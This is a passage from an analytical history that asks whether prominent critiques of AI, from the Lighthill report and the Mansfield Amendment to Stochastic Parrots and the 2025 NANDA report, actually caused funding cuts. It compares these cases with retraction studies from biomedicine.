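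Robot research did not stop at once. By 1973 Michie's group had a robot, Freddy II, that could find the parts of a wooden toy in a heap and assemble them. Williams and colleagues date the project to 1973–76, and members of the team later developed a language for programming assembly robots. But robots were no longer the department's main focus. Howe lists its main subjects over the next decade as automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation.

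The department did some of its best-known work in these years. David Warren developed an efficient version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Bundy's group wrote a program that solved school mechanics problems written in English. Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped revive neural networks, completed his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1977 under Longuet-Higgins.

The size of the financial loss is much less clear. Howe, Bushell, and Williams and colleagues give no yearly grant totals, so the usual evidence is that the department had only four academic staff in 1979. That number overstates the decline, because Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin moved to Edinburgh's computer science department that same year and Michie's unit was also separate from the department. To know how far the staff had shrunk, we would also need a comparable figure from before 1973.

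The evidence for a lean period is good, but it doesn't show how much money British AI lost because of the report. The claim that the report caused cuts worldwide is weaker still. American agencies had their own reasons for tightening funding in those years, and membership of the main American AI society almost tripled between 1973 and 1978.

The report's clearest effect may have been on how British AI was divided. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie wrote that the report had forced a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who studied the mind and those who built knowledge into machines. He was hardly impartial, but Lighthill had recommended that division.

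### The 1982 review and the Alvey programme

British AI recovered in the early 1980s. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey programme, a £350 million programme in advanced information technology that included AI. Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to fifteen. Lam reports an official assessment that the programme added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research across Britain.

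In October 1982, shortly before the launch, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI for the SRC's successor. Their recommendations included a significant improvement in Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had supported Lighthill in print in 1973, and Lighthill had listed both men among the people who helped him.

The will to spend seems to have come before their review. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a large national programme to build computers for AI, and British officials feared falling behind. Lam considers that project the main reason for AI's recovery in Britain, while Howe gives more credit to expert systems, which had begun to prove useful. According to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues, the research council had already met in September 1982 to plan work on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and the results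 became part of Alvey. Under the new name, officials could also fund AI without using the label that Needham had called pernicious.

Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer may have influenced how much of the new money went to Edinburgh, but they probably were not the reason it was offered. Edinburgh itself was part of the reason, since Warren's Prolog, written during the lean years, strongly influenced the Japanese project.

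Lighthill wrote to the council's chairman that November to defend his report, and complained about people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry. The Alvey programme partly matched what he wanted, because it paid for joint projects between universities and companies. But intelligent robotics was one of the four subjects in which Edinburgh expanded.

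## What else moved American AI money between 1965 and 1990?

American agencies had several reasons unrelated to published critiques for cutting or redirecting AI spending. Some of these took effect in the same years as *Perceptrons* and the ALPAC report, which can make both texts look more influential than they were.

### Slower growth after 1965

Federal money for science grew fastest in the late 1950s and early 1960s, helped by alarm over Sputnik. The science policy writer David Dickson, whom Olazaran cites, dates the slowdown to about 1965. Around the same time, AI research suffered two losses that people often blame on critics. Spending on machine translation fell in fiscal 1965, and the Army's neural network contract at SRI ended in January 1966.

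An older approach can lose funding when budget growth slows, even if the total budget never falls. If an officer's $10 million budget grows by 20% in a year, the officer can put $2 million into new fields without closing anything. If growth drops to 2%, the officer has only $200,000 to spare, and any larger new programme has to take money from an existing one. Denicoff's remark that research money seldom grows and mostly gets redistributed describes this second situation.

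The slowdown explains why officers had to choose between fields, but not why they chose as they did. ARPA took on SRI's robot project soon after the Army stopped paying for the institute's neural networks. According to a report that Olazaran cites, ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. The agency had by then settled on symbolic AI. Critics could still have influenced that choice.

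### The Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War, many in Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research. The best-known response, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, was section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969). From 19 November 1969, it barred the Defense Department from spending that year's money on any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

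Histories disagree about the date. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, places a law of this kind in 1973, but Congress had softened the rule in 1970, after the strict wording had been in force for less than eleven months. From 7 October 1970, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that a project have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, "a potential relationship" to a military function.

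Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to find out what the rule had done. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, finished in June 1970, gives the results of the department's review of its basic research:

| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | Share disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
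| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

The disqualified projects accounted for $8.8 million of the $379 million available that year, or about 2%. This understates the loss, because agencies paid for most projects in yearly instalments and would probably have renewed many of the disqualified ones. But ARPA, the main funder of AI, dropped no projects.

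Military officials told the auditors that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant. ARPA seems to have used this approach when it planned to spend $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioural scientists at two universities. It justified the spending partly by suggesting that the tools could help explain why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War had shot down so many enemy aircraft. GAO thought that the National Science Foundation (NSF) might be a more suitable sponsor.

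Richard O'Brien of Cornell called Rosenblatt "a victim of the Mansfield amendment". The Navy's decisions make this more plausible for his later work, on memory in rats and planets around other stars, than for his perceptrons. The Navy disqualified one study of learning because its subjects were rats and primates instead of people, and it dropped 13 of the 31 astronomy projects that GAO checked. A machine that recognised pictures would have been much easier to justify, because surveillance was first on ONR's list of acceptable naval functions.

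The amendment may have done more harm by changing what officials felt able to propose. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* argues that it damaged ARPA even after Congress softened it, because the agency moved from basic research towards applications. But that move had already begun. ARPA's director told a House committee that in late 1967 and early 1968 he and his deputy had reviewed every project for military value, and that section 203 only restated the criteria they were using. For ARPA, the law largely recorded a policy change, though it also forced managers to justify each project in writing.

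The two laws also limited military research spending, and these limits barely changed. The limit for the armed services and defence agencies together fell from $7.22 billion in fiscal 1970 to $7.05 billion in fiscal 1971. The limit for the group of agencies that included ARPA rose slightly, from $450.2 million to $452.8 million. Prices were rising by more than 5% a year, so both limits fell modestly in real terms. Congress also said in the 1970 law that NSF should provide a larger share of the support for basic science, and the government had already asked for more NSF money to rescue good projects that the military was dropping. Some researchers therefore kept their funding but received it from a different funder.

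### Milestones and speech recognition

In the mid-1970s, DARPA (called ARPA until 1972) put more pressure on its AI laboratories and began to insist that research proposals include milestones, or dated targets. According to Telepolis, Les Earnest of Stanford's AI laboratory objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". J. C. R. Licklider, who had started the agency's generous support for computing in the early 1960s, returned for a second term but failed to get a new research programme approved.

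George Heilmeier became director of the agency in January 1975. He pressed the university laboratories to work on real military problems and broke with custom by choosing Licklider's successor, Colonel David Russell, himself. In August, Russell (1975) warned McCarthy that Stanford had asked for considerably more than the agency had budgeted. He raised no scientific objection to the work in that message.

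The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* attributes some of AI's funding troubles to controversy over its social, ethical and philosophical implications. Heilmeier's complaint was more practical because he wanted research that the armed forces could use, whereas Lighthill had mainly complained that general-purpose robots were poor science. An official acting only on the Lighthill report would have had less reason to target speech recognition, which had little to do with robots.

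The agency began its Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 to build, within five years, a machine that could understand connected sentences drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary with an error rate below 10%. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy met the goal in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood about 95% of test sentences from five speakers. Systems from two other contractors understood fewer than half.

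DARPA then let the programme end after spending about $15 million, rather than fund a second five years. Harpy had succeeded partly because it accepted only sentences that fitted a very restricted grammar. Its test task was to find abstracts of computer science papers, and it was far from being able to take orders from a pilot. A more patient director might have treated Harpy as a good start, but Heilmeier had already criticised the programme for its weak connection to military needs.

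Pierce's 1969 attack on speech recognition does not explain this decision well, because the agency had started the programme despite it. The objection that mattered in 1976 came from Heilmeier, who controlled the money and did not need to publish it or convince anyone outside the agency.

### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

The Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates the first AI winter to 1974–1980. If total AI funding didn't fall in those years, a critique can't have caused a general decline.

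Haigh's main evidence against a winter is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, which people usually call a golden age.

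This is good evidence that interest in AI was growing, but it measures people and words, and a winter is partly about money. Joining a society costs little, and many members worked in other fields. If total AI funding had stayed the same between 1973 and 1978, funding per SIGART member would have fallen by about 65%. A young researcher looking for a grant could have experienced that as a winter even though no agency had cut its funding.

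Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered. ARPA had given most of its AI money to a few laboratories, so a stricter director could hurt them badly while AI spread to dozens of other universities. People at those laboratories also wrote most of the memoirs. A loss of privilege at MIT and Stanford therefore seems a better description than a collapse of the field, at least until someone compares yearly grant totals with the membership figures.

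### The warnings of 1984

By 1984 companies were spending heavily on expert systems. Several of the field's leaders were worried, including Minsky and Schank, who warned that enthusiasm had become excessive and would end in disappointment.

Haigh exaggerates slightly in *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on the history of the field's name, by saying that everything in McDermott's worst case of that year had happened by 1989. McDermott had imagined the Japanese government getting out of computing immediately, but Olazaran, writing in 1991, describes Japan's Fifth Generation project as still running, with a successor planned. Money for neural networks was also increasing. Haigh says that people used "AI" mainly for the symbolic approach from the 1970s to the 1990s, which helps to explain how neural networks could prosper under other names during a winter.

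The warnings probably had little to do with the fall that followed. Minsky and the others predicted the effects of inflated promises that were already being made. If companies and agencies had taken the warnings seriously in 1984, expectations would have come down earlier and the later disappointment would have been milder.

### Strategic Computing and its new director

The largest government project at risk was Strategic Computing, a DARPA program that started in 1983 and cost about $1 billion over ten years. War on the Rocks describes its plan as a pyramid, with better microelectronics and new computer designs at the base, military applications such as interpreting photographs in the middle, and AI at the top. Each layer relied on progress in the ones below, so problems there could delay the AI work. The plan also let a later manager cut the AI and keep paying for fast computers, which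 had many other uses.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) follows the programme from 1983 to 1993. A passage quoted by the Good Science Project describes how new contracting laws in the 1980s changed the way the agency commissioned research. In the 1960s and 1970s, an office director such as Licklider could telephone a researcher and ask for a project. The new laws required managers to publish an announcement and wait thirty days for bids. This made it harder to direct money to a favoured laboratory, but an office director could still decide how much to spend on a whole field.

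In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office and sharply cut its spending on AI. He had already published his doubts about the field. He regarded expert systems as little more than clever programming, and he thought DARPA should fund technologies that were about to take off, but he did not think AI was one of them.

Schwartz would very probably have made the same cuts if he had held the same opinions and never written them down. This looks at first like the clearest case of a critic causing a funding shift, because he was both the critic and the funder. But his writing recorded a belief that he acted on once he had a budget to control. Heilmeier had put similar pressure on AI twelve years earlier without having written a famous attack on it.

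The publication would matter more if it had helped Schwartz get the job. An agency that wants to reduce a programme can appoint a known sceptic, as the SRC may have done with Lighthill. The publication would then have affected the budget by making Schwartz's opinions known rather than by persuading anyone that AI was failing. Only DARPA's records of the appointment could show whether this happened.

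Schwartz's judgement is also hard to separate from what he saw when he arrived. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and often failed when a problem fell slightly outside their rules, and many of the companies that had bought them were disappointed. Another director might have made smaller cuts, but few would have given AI everything its supporters had expected in 1983.

### The market for AI computers

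Private money left symbolic AI in the same years for a reason almost unrelated to critics. In the early 1980s, companies such as Symbolics sold very expensive computers built to run symbolic AI programs written in LISP quickly. By 1987, ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and other makers could run LISP well enough at a much lower price, and the market for the specialized machines collapsed.

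Customers who switched to cheaper computers hadn't necessarily lost faith in AI, and some kept running the same programs. But investors and journalists saw well-known AI companies failing and could easily have taken this as a judgement on the whole field. The collapse came in the year Schwartz was appointed, so a historian who relied only on dates could attribute to him some of the damage that Sun caused.

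### Neural networks return

Cheap, general-purpose computers helped neural network research by letting researchers simulate a large network without building one in hardware. Researchers also had a method for training networks with several layers, after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986.

Rosenblatt's learning rule compares a unit's answer with the right answer, but nobody can say what the right answer is for a hidden unit in the middle of a network. Backpropagation gives each hidden unit a share of the blame for the errors at the output:

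error of a hidden unit = slope × sum of (weight to each output unit × error of that output unit)

The slope measures how much the unit's output changes when its input changes slightly. The method therefore needs units whose output changes smoothly, unlike the perceptron's units, which switched abruptly from 0 to 1. Suppose a hidden unit has a slope of 0.25 and feeds one output unit through a weight of 2. If the output unit's error is 0.1, the hidden unit's error is 0.25 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.05. Each weight leading into the hidden unit then changes by the learning rate times this error times the input through that weight, much as in Rosenblatt's rule. In a deeper network, the same calculation gives the errors for each earlier layer in turn.

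NETtalk caused more excitement than any other demonstration. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained this network to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and predicted the pronunciation of the middle one. It had about 18,000 adjustable connections, nearly three times as many as SRI's Minos had in the 1960s, and training took roughly 12 hours on an ordinary laboratory computer. NETtalk reached 95% accuracy on the 1,024 words it was trained on and 78% on new text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial product based on hand-written rules that had taken years to develop, still read better than NETtalk, which was developed in a summer.

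Many of the new researchers came from outside AI. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed that a network could store memories much as a magnetic material settles into a stable state, and other physicists followed him into the subject. The American Institute of Physics organised two of the first meetings, which had 60 participants in 1985 and 160 in 1986. An engineering conference in San Diego drew 1,500 people in June 1987. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and 18% from computer science. Physicists and engineers had probably heard less about the 1969 verdict than AI students had.

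### A favourable report

DARPA began a study of neural networks in October 1987, four months after the San Diego conference. Its sponsor was Jasper Lupo, who managed research on automatic target recognition in the agency's smart weapons programme. Lupo was looking for reasons to fund neural networks while Schwartz, in another part of DARPA, was cutting funding for their old rival, symbolic AI.

The study had the same weakness as the commissioned reviews that went against AI, because people with known opinions ran it. Bernard Widrow directed it, and Grossberg and Hopfield were among the consultants. After the study ended in February 1988, DARPA considered a proposal to spend $390 million over eight years. Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. Lupo said publicly that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb".

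DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year, compared with the $49 million a year in the proposal. A trade journalist attributed the agency's caution to the $500 million it had spent on AI in the previous ten years. Craig Fields, its deputy director for research, called the programme a gamble. He said DARPA was betting, based on small networks' modest results on small problems, that large networks would do well on large problems, and that theory could not yet support this. One goal was therefore to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established methods on tasks such as recognising continuous speech.

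The study cannot have started the revival, which was already well under way. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT counted about 200 active researchers in 1986 and 1,200 in 1988. DARPA didn't expect work under its new programme to begin until July 1989. By that year most other large American science funders, including NSF and ONR, had also started neural network programmes, as had the European Community and the West German government. DARPA may have encouraged some of them, but it is more likely that most were responding to the same results and the same crowded conferences.

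The study may still have helped bring about DARPA's own $33 million in funding. Lupo was already interested, but he had to persuade an agency that had ignored neural networks for twenty years, which would have been harder without a long technical report and a list of eminent consultants. It is harder to credit the study with the amount, since DARPA gave less than a third of the proposed yearly sum. Defence budget cuts then caused the programme further trouble.

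To explain why DARPA had waited so long, the study repeated the familiar story that the agency had "largely abandoned" neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Denicoff, however, recalled that Rosenblatt had never managed to get ARPA money. The familiar story was more useful to Lupo's side because it presented the new programme as correcting an old mistake. Minsky and Papert had not changed their minds. They reissued the book in 1988 with new criticism of backpropagation, but the funding continued.

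## Which prominent critiques of AI were followed by no cut?

Many other well-known critiques of AI had as little effect on total funding as the 1988 reissue of *Perceptrons*. Histories of AI winters usually leave them out, which makes critiques look more damaging than they are. The seven hand-picked examples below all drew wide attention in their day.

### Thinking machines, 1961 to 1983

Mortimer Taube, who had a doctorate in philosophy and had developed an early method of indexing documents for retrieval, attacked the General Problem Solver in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). This program, by Newell and Simon, solved puzzles by repeatedly reducing the difference between the current position and the goal. According to *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024), Taube thought its abstract rules had little to do with how people solve problems, which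 depends heavily on context. He also worried that speculative research was taking public money from more pressing needs. He wrote that critics of science could expect to be "pilloried and what is worse, disregarded".

Taube's book reached influential readers, including Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory and reviewed it seriously in 1962. But Colin Garvey, in *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist* (2021), finds that most people have since forgotten it. Funding for AI grew almost immediately after the book came out. ARPA opened its computing office in 1962 and, according to the National Research Council, turned AI from a collection of small projects into a large field. Project MAC at MIT alone gave AI about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, with few specific objectives. IBM did lose interest in AI around this time, but the internal report that opposed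 broad support for AI there was written for IBM's own managers in about 1960, before Taube's book.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation set up to serve the US Air Force, recruited Hubert Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon led, according to Brey (2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that early success had been followed by stagnation in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. For example, Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

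Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common source. People are vaguely aware of things they are not attending to, can tell what is essential in a problem, and tolerate ambiguity, whereas a digital computer needs everything spelled out in separate steps. He therefore expected progress in formal tasks such as simple logic, but very little in understanding ordinary language. He compared AI researchers to alchemists whose success in extracting mercury from what looked like dirt led them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Before anyone invested "more time and money", he wanted them to ask whether human thought could be broken into such steps.

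According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, the RAND manager Paul Armer had expected an impartial critic and delayed Dreyfus's paper, which then became a best seller. Papert drafted a long reply at MIT, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), with a chapter headed "Liars?". An MIT chess program had beaten Dreyfus in 1967, which embarrassed him but did little to answer his point about language.

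Historians disagree about whether ARPA then cut its AI funding. The National Research Council reports that ARPA's funding of Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not diminish much after 1969, although the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, writes that ARPA began to cut AI funding at the start of the 1970s, and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered contracts worth two million dollars a year shrinking to almost nothing. Neither source gives yearly totals for the period. Moravec blamed researchers who had promised ARPA too much and then promised still more in the next proposal. By his account, the cuts and Dreyfus's paper had a common cause, since Dreyfus had based his critique on the same broken promises.

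Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, made a moral argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his conclusion that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". A funder could accept this and still expect AI to work, so the book fits the definition of a critique only loosely, but it was prominent. Lederberg wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that the New York Times Book Review had asked for and accepted his review, though as far as he knew it never appeared. DARPA was already pressing its laboratories for military results when the book came out, so Weizenbaum cannot have started that pressure.

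In his second attack, published in The New York Review of Books in 1983, he called the ambitions behind Japan's Fifth Generation project as absurd as those of Newell and Simon 25 years earlier. He was largely right, since American computer scientists later judged the project a failure. But the timing was even less favorable than for his first attack. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, was touring American universities warning that Japan would take over the computer industry, and Garvey credits this alarm with reviving AI funding. Officials who feared falling behind Japan had little reason to heed a warning that competing was pointless. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to National Research Council figures that include Strategic Computing.

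### Deep learning and large language models

By 2018 deep learning, which uses neural networks with many adjustable layers, dominated AI. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten limits of the approach. Among other things, he thought the networks needed too much data, performed badly in situations unlike their training examples, and could not reliably tell causes from correlations. He wanted researchers to combine deep learning with symbolic methods, and he warned that inflated expectations might bring another AI winter.

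No AI winter followed Marcus's critique. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which was building ever larger networks. DARPA did not need Marcus to point out the limits of deep learning before it announced more than $2 billion for AI in September 2018, much of it for machines that could reason about context. John Launchbury, a DARPA office director, had been describing those limits in similar terms in early 2017.

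*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, argued against making large language models ever larger. These models learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. Bender and her colleagues argued that enlarging them used a lot of energy, and that the models absorbed prejudices from the web. They also argued that the models strung words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", and that readers would mistake the fluent result for understanding. They recommended smaller, carefully documented collections of text, and asked researchers to weigh the costs before building anything bigger.

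"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" became famous before it was published because of a dispute at Google. The company told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and she lost her job in the dispute that followed in December 2020. Google maintained that she had resigned. Few critiques can have been better known inside a funder, yet Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. In early 2023, Microsoft made a further investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion. ChatGPT had been released a few weeks earlier, so investors could try it.

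### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three discs and 1,023 with ten. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Near that point their reasoning also got shorter, although they had room to write more, and giving them the correct procedure hardly helped.

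Alex Lawsen replied to Apple's paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the AI model Claude and later described as partly a joke. He objected first that solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, more than a model could write out within its output limit, though models could write a short program that produced the moves. His second objection was that Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. The second objection is plainly right, but the first explains only some of the failures, because others happened well within the limit.

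The dispute mattered less to funders than the models' later performance. In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion that year, about twice the 2025 figure, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. More of this money goes to data centres than to research, and not all of it is for AI, but a company that had lost faith in such models would be unlikely to double its spending on the machines that run them.

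### The 95% report and the stock market

The other critique of 2025 seemed to lower share prices within a day. On Monday 18 August, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) described a study by NANDA, an MIT group that works on networks of AI agents. According to the study, 95% of organisations had received no return from generative AI, on which American companies had spent $35 billion to $40 billion. On Tuesday, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 3.5%, and those in the software company Palantir fell more than 9%.

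The evidence was weaker than the headline implied. Gizmodo quotes the report's statement that most pilots had "no measurable" effect on profit and loss, which is different from no effect. Accounts of the sample also conflict. Gizmodo reports 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, while Climateer Investing's *GenAI FOMO has spurred businesses to light nearly $40 billion on fire* (2025), a repost from The Register, reports 52 interviews and 153 survey responses.

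Economists would check the link to share prices with an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from its usual relation to the market. They attribute the difference, called the abnormal return, to the announcement if no other important news arrived at the same time.

Fudzilla's *Tech investors run scared after MIT says most AI projects are useless* reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.7% that Tuesday. If Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the index, it should have lost 1.4%. It lost 3.5%, so its abnormal return was −2.1%. That is more than $80 billion for a company worth over $4 trillion.

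Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of 'bubble' in AI*, names remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a second cause of the fall, and The Stack adds reports that Meta had frozen hiring for AI. An event study cannot show how much of the fall each caused. The timing also counts slightly against the NANDA explanation, because anyone who read Estrada's article on Monday morning had a whole trading day to sell before the fall. Fortune (2025) suspected that nervous investors were looking for reasons to sell, since Altman had been talking about private start-ups and not the listed companies whose shares fell. On that view, investors used the NANDA report to justify selling they already wanted to do.

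The fall did not last either. The Nasdaq, an index heavy with technology companies, rose 1.9% that Friday after the chairman of the Federal Reserve hinted at lower interest rates. Ten weeks after the sell-off, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Investors trade shares with one another, so a fall in share prices does not reduce a laboratory's funding unless it lasts long enough to make raising new capital harder.

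### Money that moved inside the field

A defender of the critics could reply that total funding is the wrong measure. Some critics wanted AI researchers to work on different things, and funding for a new line of work counts as a shift even while the whole field grows.

Research on bias is the best example of criticism followed by new funding. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women in photographs, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A year later, the US National Science Foundation and Amazon announced up to $20 million for research on fairness in AI. *Gender Shades* may well have contributed, since it came first and dealt with the same specific subject, although other studies of bias were also circulating. *Stochastic Parrots* (2021) came too late to start that programme, but it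 helped to create a new institute, which Gebru opened in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. Her dismissal from Google probably influenced the donors at least as much as the paper's argument did.

These sums are far smaller than the billions going into larger models, so research on bias may have received more money but a smaller share of the field's funding.

The symbolic era is a more doubtful case. AI researchers did turn from general problem solvers to expert systems, as Taube or Dreyfus might have wished. But Feigenbaum and his colleagues began DENDRAL, the first well-known expert system, in 1965, before Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* came out that December.

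### Four differences from the critiques that preceded cuts

The table sets the seven cases beside the three best-known critiques that people associate with a loss of funding. Several entries are rough judgements.

| Critique | Did a funder commission it? | Few funders? | Rival ready? | Results improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Associated with a cut* | | | | |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes, human translators | No |
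| *Perceptrons*, 1969 | No | Yes | Yes, symbolic AI | No |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Partly, older disciplines | Slowly |
| *No cut, or none traced to it* | | | | |
| Taube, 1961 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | No, but RAND did | Yes | No | In places |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | No | Yes | No | In places |
| Marcus, 2018 | No | No | Not yet | Yes |
| *Stochastic Parrots*, 2021 | No | Several | No | Yes |
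| Apple, 2025 | No | Several | No | Yes |
| NANDA, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |

The number of funders is a poor way to distinguish critiques that were followed by cuts from those that were not. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, yet AI had more funding after Taube's attack than before it. Dependence on one funder makes a cut more damaging, but the funder still needs a reason to make it.

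Whether a funder commissioned the critique seems to matter more, though partly because funders order reviews of work they already doubt. Pierce made similar complaints about two fields, which allows a rough comparison. The agencies that had requested the ALPAC report cut translation research, but DARPA started a speech programme two years after his unsolicited letter. A commissioned review can also influence funders who didn't order it. According to the National Research Council, the Lighthill report led the US Defense Department to set up its own panel, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics.

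If a critique offers an alternative that is ready to fund, an official persuaded by it can move the money there. Dreyfus offered none, because he thought real progress would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. An ARPA official who agreed with him completely would have had to give up on the goal of AI or keep funding work that at least produced better programming languages and chess programs.

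Whether results were improving distinguishes the critiques followed by cuts from the others about as well as whether a rival approach existed. The two factors are hard to separate, because an approach that has stalled makes its rivals look better. Anyone filling in those columns also knows which approaches later prospered, and that may influence the entries. The ten selected cases therefore only suggest the hypothesis that a cut is most likely when a sceptical funder commissioned the critique, results have stalled and an alternative is available. Even official advice may not lead to a cut if the person who controls the budget disagrees, as Lawrence Roberts of DARPA did with the committee that opposed the agency's speech programme.

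## What do statistical studies of other sciences show?

AI has had only a dozen or so critiques famous enough to study, too few to estimate how much a typical critique changes. Researchers who study science itself have counted hundreds or thousands of cases in medicine, psychology and economics. Most of these researchers measured citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, because they are much easier to count than grants.

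### Fields around a retracted article

Journals retract articles, or withdraw them from the scientific record, most often because the results are false or unreliable. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examined whether a retraction also harmed other people's work on the same subject, using 1,104 biomedical articles retracted by 2009.

Azoulay and colleagues found that work using PubMed, a public index of biomedical research that can list the articles closest in subject to any other. PubMed compares keywords that professional indexers assign, so authors cannot dissociate their papers from a disgraced subject by relabelling them. The researchers kept only related articles that had appeared before the retraction and shared no author with the retracted article. The quality of these articles could no longer change, but other researchers could become less willing to cite them.

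The controls were the articles printed immediately before and after each related article in the same journal issue. They were the same age and had a similar readership, but usually covered a different subject. The full comparison included about 60,000 related articles and 110,000 controls. Citations to the two groups had followed the same trend before the retractions. Afterwards, the related articles lost 5.7% of their yearly citations relative to the controls, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 3% to 8%. The gap kept widening for years. The retracted articles themselves lost 69%.

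The effect on related articles depended on the reason for the retraction. If the results still stood, for example because a publisher had printed an article twice by mistake, related articles lost no citations. Among the 589 retractions that left the results clearly unusable, related articles lost 7.8% of their citations when the reason was fraud and none, on average, when it was honest error. The difference between fraud and honest error only just reaches statistical significance, so its size is very uncertain.

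Fraud and honest error both leave a finding worthless, so a researcher who cared only about the evidence would have similar reasons to avoid the subject after either. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that academics also feared for their reputations. Papers with an author at a private company, where academic standing matters less, kept citing related articles almost as much as before. But researchers may also have taken one fraud as a sign that others in the same field were more likely, which would be a sensible response to evidence.

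Azoulay and colleagues also studied funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research. They compared 411 fields around unusable articles with 778 fields around the neighbours of those articles. After a retraction, NIH funding fell by about 74% relative to the control fields (confidence interval 66% to 81%), while the number of new papers fell by only 27% (11% to 39%). Joshua Krieger, one of the researchers, told MIT News that fraud cases accounted for most of the decline in both funding and citations.

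The fall of three quarters was from a small base, since these fields received on average little more than one NIH grant a year. The measure also counts a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years. If a biochemist keeps an NIH grant but switches from a protein with a tainted literature to a similar one, the first field is counted as losing the money, even though no NIH panel has decided anything. The figure therefore combines the decisions of funders and scientists, which are hard to separate without data on rejected applications.

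### Ordinary criticism

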